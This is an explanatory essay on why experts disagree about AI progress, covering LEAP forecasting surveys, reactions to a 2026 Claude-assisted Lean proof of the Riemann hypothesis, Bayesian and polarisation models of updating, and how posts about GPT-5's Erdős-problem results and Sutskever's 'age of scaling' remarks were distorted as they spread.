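According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters (people selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public. The computer scientists and economists are mostly professors. Of the industry group, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP reaches a small number of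 the people the AAAI survey largely missed.

The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
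- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is a demanding standard, though it excludes robots. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession may be far better than the 90th percentile, so the two versions could be reached in different years.

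LEAP panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, if it happened at all. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date for AGI applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century, but a journalist would probably leave out that condition and write that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the conditional chances by the 80% gives rough overall chances.

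| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers and assumes the chance grows steadily between 2050 and 2065.

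Forecasters must also predict when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when AGI arrives. After the arguments of September 2026, a forecaster could reasonably expect AGI in 2040, followed by five years of dispute, and so answer 2045.

The years from 2039 to 2065 describe the uncertainty in a typical expert's forecast, not the spread of opinion among the experts. The published range would be the same if every expert agreed on exactly those dates, or if a quarter of them expected AGI by 2030 and another quarter expected it after 2090, as long as the medians stayed where they were.

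### Who disagrees with whom

The panel's first three waves show the disagreement more clearly. In them, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The most confident quarter said at least 81%, and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. Experts also estimated what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The top quarter said 50% or more, and the bottom quarter said 10% or less.

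Profession explains little of this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its four groups of experts in pairs on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress than another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the 32 may be real, but the comparisons overlap too much for a firm conclusion. With groups of about 70 to 120 people, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

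Still, the result counts against the popular view that economists doubt AI and people in the industry believe in it. Many computer scientists agree with the economists on the panel who expect slow progress, and just as many economists disagree with them.

The clearest divide is between the experts and the public. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more progress in 21%. In wave 8, the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

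The median superforecaster said 2028. In 2025, superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts on the questions where the two groups differed. The two groups have since switched places, which suggests that superforecasters are not consistently more cautious.

### A vote reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most striking early numbers was misinterpreted at first. The survey's first wave described three scenarios for AI ability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

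But nobody had asked the experts for those chances. The question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a forecast of a vote, and people with very different beliefs about AI can forecast the same vote. Here are three invented panellists:

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected vote for "rapid" |
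|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| C | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

Three panellists, A, B and C, could each expect about 23% of the panel to vote that progress was rapid, for different reasons. A thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening and trusts the panel to recognise it. B puts the chance at 10%, but expects 90% of the panel to vote for rapid progress if it happens and 15% to do so if it doesn't, so the expected vote is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or about 23%. C is certain that progress will not be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to say that it was. An average forecast of 23% could therefore come from a panel of people who all think like A, like B or like C.

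B's best answer depends on how the institute scores forecasts. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so B should say 22.5%. If it penalised the absolute error instead, B should say 15%, the result B thinks is 90% likely.

A commenter pointed out the mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had posted its findings, and the blogger titotal discussed it with the institute. The institute then corrected both the report and the post. *Introducing LEAP* now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. An automatic summary in the post's comments still describes the 23% as a chance.

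Even after the correction, the 23% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many panellists gave a personal probability instead of predicting the vote. The mistake would have been easy to make, since the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted making it.

The institute asked experts how the panel will vote because people will probably disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, but votes can be counted. titotal accepted this reasoning but proposed also asking what each expert believes. The extra question would lengthen an already long survey, but it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to know what experts think.

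Another criticism was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The commenter put the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand, while some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. A LEAP report co-author, speaking unofficially, replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. But people who disagree this much about what AI can already do are bound to disagree about 2030, even if they expect the same rate of progress.

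The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on the panel's future verdict, but respondents answer it by giving the probability that a majority will agree. The institute can therefore report the 80% as a probability without repeating the mistake.

### One peak or two?

Questions with two sides can make any group look like two camps. In autumn 2023, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived. Its *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, of the 231 who answered, 49% thought it unlikely, 45% thought it likely and 6% didn't know, which makes the field look evenly split.

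A nearly equal split can come from two separate camps or from a smooth range of opinion whose middle happens to fall near the date in the question. Of the two sets of ten invented forecasts described earlier, one is evenly spread from 2028 to 2064 and the other forms two clusters, yet both would divide five against five if the researchers had to say whether AGI was likely by 2046. For the same reason, AAAI's 76% doesn't show how close together its respondents' views were. It does show that doubters were a large majority of those who answered.

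LEAP's figures are more informative because they include a median as well as a low and a high figure. If the experts had formed two tight groups, the median would normally fall inside the larger one. On the Millennium Prize question, that would put it near 30% or 81%, but it was 60%. On drug sales, the cutoffs for the bottom and top quarters were 10% and 50%, and the median was 25%. So at least some experts held views between the extremes, although we can't tell how many from these figures alone.

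Answers to a broader question suggest that expert opinion clusters around one level of impact. LEAP asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 by dividing 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In the first wave, 38% of the experts gave the most weight to level 8. By the eighth wave, 53% of the same experts did. Level 8 is in the middle of the scale's upper range, where a split into two camps would have left a gap.

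Experts and superforecasters also moved closer together. The average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so experts and the public polarised in the sense that their averages moved further apart.

A chart of every expert's date for AGI, all under one definition, would be much better evidence, because impact on society isn't the same as the arrival of AGI. Judging by what LEAP has published, though, expert forecasts seem to span a wide range, with plenty of people in the middle. The executives who attract the most attention are far from that middle. *Introducing LEAP* contrasts its panel with Amodei, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.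 Anyone who follows the debate through him and LeCun will hear little from the experts whose median is 2050.

The surveys also leave unclear how researchers' views on method relate to their timelines, because AAAI's question about method gave no date and LEAP's question about timing specified no method. A researcher could tell AAAI that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI and tell LEAP that they expected AGI by 2040, but neither survey can show how many would give both answers.

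## Why the same result moves experts in opposite directions

Surveys record what experts believe, but they rarely show how one new result changes those beliefs. In November 2026, for example, people who accepted the same result drew very different lessons from it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. He guessed that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), except a series that mathematicians already understood, are complex numbers with real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The hypothesis implies that the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For one million, the estimate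 is about 78,628, the actual count is 78,498, and the square root is 1,000.

Alpöge explained who had done what in a four-page statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a comparable setting for the full problem. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, they adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

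He released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he warned that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". No referee could have read all this, so volunteers checked the code by computer within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

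1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not merely something similar.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

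### What each interpretation assumes

Two days after the release, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for a similar conclusion the same day.

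Wang considers the Riemann proof a greater intellectual feat than anything people have achieved. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 had earned a top score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. He took this to mean that models had more raw intelligence than everyday engineering and business require, and lacked only specialised knowledge and practical know-how. He argues that the proof extends this conclusion to nearly every major field. Hindustan Times reports that he therefore expects models to automate AI research soon. He meant this partly as a warning and added that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

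His argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that the problems people find hardest also demand the most of it from a machine. AI's record gives reason to doubt this. In the same month as the proof, leading models could hardly get a simulated robot to load a dishwasher. Wang can attribute that failure to missing know-how, but the same explanation would excuse almost any failure. The comparison with human achievement is also uncertain, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, although he says it is far from ready.

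LeCun replied to Musk sarcastically, asking in effect why there was still no level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, if superintelligence had arrived. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). He assumes that a superintelligence would have to learn physical skills at least as efficiently as people do.

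One reader objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point about how to count experience, though those years didn't include billions of hours of driving. Another pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, but those cars don't meet LeCun's standard of driving everywhere. A more basic limitation of LeCun's reply is that level-5 cars didn't exist before the proof either. Their absence is a good argument against Musk's claim, but it leaves open how much the proof should change anyone's view of LLMs.

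Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and said it had depended on an exceptional mathematician to guide the work, on Lean, which could check every step, and on Mathlib, which supplied more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a spectacular success that did not carry over to much else.

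His case therefore assumes that most other fields lack the ingredients of this success. The point about guidance is weaker than the point about checking, because Alpöge chose the direction but credits Claude with crucial steps that he has not yet mastered himself. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's statement describes several ideas as new.

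Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts the same point about checking but reaches a far more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, he predicts that these methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be checked the way mathematics can. Developers can test a new training method by running it, but this costs far more than checking a line of Lean, and a higher benchmark score is less conclusive than an accepted proof.

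Two other critics were concerned more with mathematics than with AI. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people value proofs because they can understand and share them. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof alone and see why the theorem is true, but nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. Their conclusion depends on the premise that a proof should provide understanding as well as certainty.

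Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expressed a similar disappointment. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That may change, because Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. A person can share the disappointment and still think Claude has shown extraordinary ability, because the unreadable draft is a small piece of evidence about a different ability, explaining a result to people.

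### How two people update on one result

Some of these people were not really contradicting one another, because they were addressing different questions. Musk wrote about whether superintelligence exists, Marcus about how widely the methods apply, and De Toffoli and Duede about what mathematicians gain. To see whether experts disagree about the evidence, we have to compare their views on a single claim, and the sufficiency claim is a useful one. Suppose a supporter gives it a probability of 80% before the proof and a sceptic gives it 20%.

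Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The supporter starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the claim and the sceptic with odds of 1 to 4. If both assign the proof a ratio of 3, the supporter's odds become 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the sceptic's become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the sceptic assigns a ratio of 1 instead, the sceptic's odds don't change.

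| Supporter's ratio | Sceptic's ratio | Supporter afterwards | Sceptic afterwards | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the proof) | (before the proof) | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| 3 | 1 | 92% | 20% | 72 |
| 3 | ½ | 92% | 11% | 81 |

In the second row, both people have become more confident in the claim and the gap between them has shrunk, so different starting points alone will not keep them apart. If they agreed on a ratio of 3 for each of four separate results, the supporter would end at 99.7% and the sceptic at 95%. The gap grows only when they assign different ratios, and they move in opposite directions only when one of the ratios is below 1.

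A sceptic could defend a ratio below 1, even for such an achievement. The full evidence includes the expert guide, the checker and the quarter of a million unreadable pages. The sceptic might think that if LLMs were on the way to general intelligence, a model able to prove the theorem would also have been able to explain it. These details could then count as evidence against the sufficiency claim, though they would have to outweigh the proof itself.

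Surprise is a poor guide to the size of the ratio, because very surprising evidence can still favour neither side. The proof was surprising. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and in October Tao had suggested 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Suppose the supporter thought that a proof in 2026 had a 3% chance if the sufficiency claim was true and a 1% chance if it was false. The ratio is 3, the same as for an expected result with chances of 90% and 30%. A sceptic who gave the proof a 1% chance in both cases was as surprised as anyone, but has no reason to change their view.

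Earlier results also reduce how much evidence a new one adds. Understanding AI recounts that in May an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and 706 further results in October. By November both researchers knew that models were extremely good at mathematics, so the Riemann proof was less informative about the sufficiency claim than it would have been in isolation. Anyone who applies a new ratio of 3 for every theorem counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

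The proof should also change some sceptics' views more than others'. Those who doubted LLMs because they thought the models could only recombine their training text must have considered a proof like this nearly impossible, so they should change their views a lot. Sceptics who care about learning from little data, or about acting in the physical world, can reasonably change theirs much less, because the proof has little to do with either.

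### When the divergence is reasonable

Two people can reasonably assign different ratios to the same data, because a ratio depends on what else they believe. Someone who agrees with Wang that intelligence is one quantity should assign the proof a high ratio, while someone who agrees with Marcus that much of the success came from the checker and the library should assign a lower one. Both are being rational if their background beliefs have support of their own.

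An expert's reaction to a result is more credible if they stated the belief behind it beforehand. Marcus's cautious response benefits from this, because he writes that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. But that prediction only compared mathematics with other fields. It would have been just as correct if models had stopped at contest problems, so it isn't enough to fully discount a proof of the hardest problem of all.

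Yudkowsky likewise says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. In one well-known example, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the hypothesis. This example supports Yudkowsky's claim less than it seems to, because it is about the danger of giving a powerful machine an open-ended goal. It doesn't imply that an AI able to prove the hypothesis must be nearly that powerful.

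Divergence is motivated when people choose a ratio because of the conclusion it leads to. One test is to ask what they would have said if the result had gone the other way. Before any evidence arrives, a person's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if success would raise it, failure must lower it. A critic who used to cite LLMs' failures at research mathematics as evidence against them can't now declare that mathematics was never relevant. Nor can supporters treat each new theorem as evidence about general intelligence but dismiss every failure at kitchen tasks as a robotics problem.

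The two changes need not be the same size, which makes motivated reasoning harder to spot. With the 3% and 1% chances given above, the proof raised the supporter's confidence from 80% to 92%, while a year without a proof would have lowered it only to 79.7%. A person may therefore celebrate a rare success and barely notice its absence without being biased.

The competing premises also lead to different predictions. If Wang is right, the ability should spread quickly to work that no program can check, once developers supply the necessary knowledge. If Marcus is right, models should remain far better at mathematics and programming than at such work. Understanding AI describes this second possibility as models solving the toughest mathematical problems but struggling to plan a wedding. People who write down their predictions now will find it harder to reinterpret the outcome later.

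### A model of scientists who distrust one another

In the examples so far, both researchers accept that the evidence is real and differ over what it means. Scientists can also diverge because they doubt the evidence their opponents produce. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models this mathematically.

Their main example is chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment, while most believe that the lasting symptoms have other causes. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same studies, yet each side distrusts the other's research. To find out whether distrust alone could keep such a dispute going, O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 "agents", imaginary scientists who all want the truth and report their data honestly:

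1. Each agent chooses between two actions. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and the agents don't know which. In fact it is better.
2. Each agent starts with a random credence, a probability between 0 and 1 that B is better. Agents with a credence of at least 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The rest use A, which teaches them nothing new.
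3. All the agents see all the results and revise their credences. Then they choose again.

When the agents trust every result equally and follow Bayes' rule, they always reach a consensus. Usually they settle on B, but sometimes unlucky early results lead them all to abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

The model changes when agents become less sure of results from people who disagree with them. They then use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. If t is the listener's credence that the reported result, E, really occurred, then:

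new credence = P(B is better | E) × t + P(B is better | not E) × (1 − t)

So the listener averages two credences, the one she would hold if the report were true and the one she would hold if it were false. Her trust depends on how far apart the two agents are:

t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two credences, m measures how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P(E) is the probability the listener gave the result beforehand. The listener fully trusts an agent who shares her credence, because d is 0 and t is 1. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals P(E), and the report does not change her credence.

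Suppose two agents have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is better, and that B would succeed 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The first agent tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises its credence to 0.88. With full trust in that report, the second agent would rise to 0.68. With m set to 2, it discounts the report and reaches only 0.45. Both agents have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the next report even less.

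The supporter and the sceptic from the earlier example start further apart, at 0.8 and 0.2. With m still at 2, d × m is 1.2. If the supporter reports the same seven successes, the supporter moves to 95% and the sceptic stays at 20%. Full trust would have taken the sceptic to 56%. The effect on the sceptic is the same as that of a likelihood ratio of 1, but here the sceptic agrees about what the data would mean and ignores the person reporting them. The sceptic also never tries B, so never gathers evidence that might change their mind.

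O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a harsher rule, where a listener who distrusts somebody enough treats that person's report as evidence for the opposite. Under this rule, the sceptic's credence would fall from 20% to 17% after hearing of the seven successes. Over time, such agents split into one group with credences above 99% and another with credences below 1%.

Under the milder rule, across all the settings they tried, half of the simulations ended in a stable split, 40% in agreement on the better action and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They caution against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings. The effect of distrust is more informative. When m is 1 or less, every agent keeps some influence on every other, so no split is permanent. At m = 1, though, agreement takes two or three times as long as it does without distrust. When m is above 1, splits can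 last, and more distrust leaves more agents believing in the worse action.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a follow-up from the same line of research, suggests how such splits might spread from one issue to another. In its model, agents who judge all evidence alike again reach consensus, but agents who trust those with similar beliefs can form factions. A similar process might help explain why doubts about LLMs so often go with long timelines, even though neither implies the other.

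### How far the model fits AI researchers

The Riemann proof is a poor example of the model's mechanism. Marcus has little sympathy for claims about AGI, but he did not treat the proof's coming from an Anthropic employee as a reason to reject it. Its source hardly mattered once the checkers had examined it. Experts still disagreed about the proof's relevance. The model leaves out this kind of disagreement because its agents all agree on what seven successes out of ten would imply.

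The model fits better where outsiders have to take a company's word. One case is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's own AI had sped up the company's progress, since outsiders can't see most of the reasoning. A supporter may accept such a figure and a critic may disregard it, partly because of what each already believes about the company. But distrust may be sensible here, because companies have an interest in how their results look, whereas the agents in the model are all honest. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the tobacco industry's selective sharing of misleading research, and another model in which scientists do better when they can discount a biased source.

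The model also oversimplifies research. Its agents choose between two options, and they all know how well A works, so they can disagree only about B. In AI, researchers who doubt LLMs are testing world models, neurosymbolic systems and continual learning, so they keep producing evidence of their own. The agents can try B whenever they like, while only a few companies can afford to train a leading LLM. The agents also see quickly whether an attempt has succeeded, but no experiment can yet settle whether present methods will reach AGI.

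The model's definition of polarisation is broader than the everyday one. A single agent who holds out against 19 others counts as a stable split, so the simulations that ended in polarisation did not all produce two large camps. It is also impossible to tell from a real split alone what caused it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) finds that a wish to agree with one's peers can also produce stable polarisation, and describes this as a "how-possibly" result, one that shows what could happen rather than what did. The remedies for distrust and conformity are almost completely different. No one appears to have measured m for AI researchers, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters moved closer together between its first and eighth surveys, which is not what one would expect if they strongly distrusted each other.

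When distrust is the problem, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest bringing in a neutral group that both sides might believe. Something similar happened with the Riemann proof. Within a day, people who had no part in the work had run independent checkers on it, which left little to argue about except what the proof meant.

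## How social media changes the argument

Musk and LeCun argued about the Riemann proof on X, where Musk said in five words that superintelligence had arrived. A post of that length has no room for a definition, a probability or a date. Longer, more careful statements can lose these details when other people summarise them, as happened with a literature search, an interview and an open letter in 2025 and 2026.

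### GPT-5 and the "unsolved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one, roughly, as open or solved. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and they searched for more, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

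In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. They explain that "open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution without finding one.

The claim grew as OpenAI's staff passed it on. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it from the researcher Sebastien Bubeck to Sellke and then to Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science.

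| Writer | Wording | What a reader could still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, 11 October | GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago" | The solution was old |
| Sellke | Ten problems were "listed as open" | The status came from a list |
| Weil | Ten problems were "previously unsolved" and had "been open for decades" | Neither |

Weil turned Sellke's description of the website into a false statement about mathematics. Bubeck added to the confusion with a second post saying that GPT-5 had "found" a solution, which can mean either locating an existing proof or coming up with a new one. According to Marcus's *Erdosgate*, about 100,000 people viewed the post.

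Bloom replied on X that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". Bubeck deleted his post the next day and later explained at length that he was excited about searching existing knowledge, not about AI discovering new results on its own. The Decoder slightly misquoted Bloom's correction as "misinterpretation", which moves some of the blame from the writer to the readers.

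Critics then oversimplified in the other direction. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had crawled the web for solutions, which he admitted was a slight oversimplification, and quoted a friend who compared it to googling an answer. But the paper that settled problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. It proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, so an ordinary search would probably have missed it. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper about a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that connected the two. GPT-5 also produced a new idea for problem 848 that helped Sawhney and Sellke settle it, along with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

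This distinction matters for the sufficiency claim. Ten original proofs would have been strong evidence in October 2025 that LLMs could do more than recombine what people had written. What the LLMs had found was ten forgotten references, which was evidence that they had become excellent research assistants. Many critics of LLMs could accept that without changing their minds.

### What AI has since done on these problems

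The mistake happened again on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price believed that an LLM had solved problem 333 on its own. A few hours after Barreto posted the proof, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly.

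By 4 January 2026 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

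The kind of claim Weil made was false in October, true on a small scale by January, and true of a problem that mathematicians cared about by May. Anyone who still cites his post to show that LLMs can only look things up is relying on a conclusion that was too strong at the time and is now wrong.

Posts about these successes leave out the number of failures. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems listed as open. Its system had solved four and found existing solutions to nine more, so a person who saw only those 13 results would have missed about 98% of the outcomes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts in which one to two per cent succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Tao warned at the time that positive results go viral while negative ones rarely appear.

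*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tried to measure how often models succeed, counting failed attempts as well. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Each of five models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. A low average on hard problems doesn't rule out a few remarkable successes, such as the unit distance result, but it is a much better guide than those successes to how a model would do on a problem chosen at random.

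### Sutskever and the end of scaling

The post about Erdős problems contained a factual error, while Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel contained an ambiguous phrase. Sutskever said that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, which can mean at least two things. Larger models might stop improving, or they might keep improving but never learn as well as people do.

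Many summaries quoted Sutskever's phrase without his explanation. The blog post *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* lists "The 'age of scaling' is over" as his starting point and adds that he thinks the returns have started to flatten. A reader could easily conclude that he had joined the people who consider LLMs the wrong path. Summaries also tend to omit his estimate that a system able to learn like a person might be five to twenty years away, so readers miss that he still expected such a system fairly soon.

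On 28 November, he clarified on X that scaling would keep helping but leave something important missing. The Decoder (2025) updated its article to say that he had walked back his comments about the end of scaling. That is a little unfair, because he had already said in the interview that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. He made the same point more briefly in the later post.

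Even the clarification lost a qualification when others repeated it. Blockchain.News' *AI Scaling Trends* (2025), citing a post by another account as its source, turned it into advice for industry leaders. It said the missing element would remain absent from "AI systems", without mentioning that Sutskever meant systems built by current methods. His own company exists to look for that element, so he presumably doesn't think all future AI will lack it.

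He caused some of the confusion himself by declining to describe his technical ideas, so nobody could say precisely what was missing or how to recognise it. Supporters of scaling could quote the half of his post about continued improvement, and critics could quote the other half. He fits best among those who think one or two advances are missing, but that is hard to see from either half alone.

### The letter from 150 mathematicians

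In June 2026 a social media post set 150 sceptical mathematicians against an impressed Terence Tao. Tao had in fact signed the mathematicians' letter.

The letter is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). A working group drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It is mainly about how mathematicians should work with AI. It warns about convincing but wrong proofs, failure to credit earlier work, pressure to choose problems that suit machines, and companies that announce results by press release. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to take responsibility for anything they publish with its help.

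Under the heading "Don't believe the hype," the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advises governments to consult experts. It doesn't deny any particular result, and its preamble allows that AI may already have begun a significant chapter in the history of mathematics.

News reports gave that heading more prominence. The Star put it in the headline of *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) and reported that over 150 professors had signed. Tangermann, in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*, described the declaration as perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet and said it cast doubt on claims of a revolution in mathematics. He also covered the worries about academic jobs and the use of mathematicians' work as training data, but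 not in the headline. This coverage turned the letter into a verdict on AI's ability, which made a famous mathematician who admired some of AI's results look like an opponent of AI.

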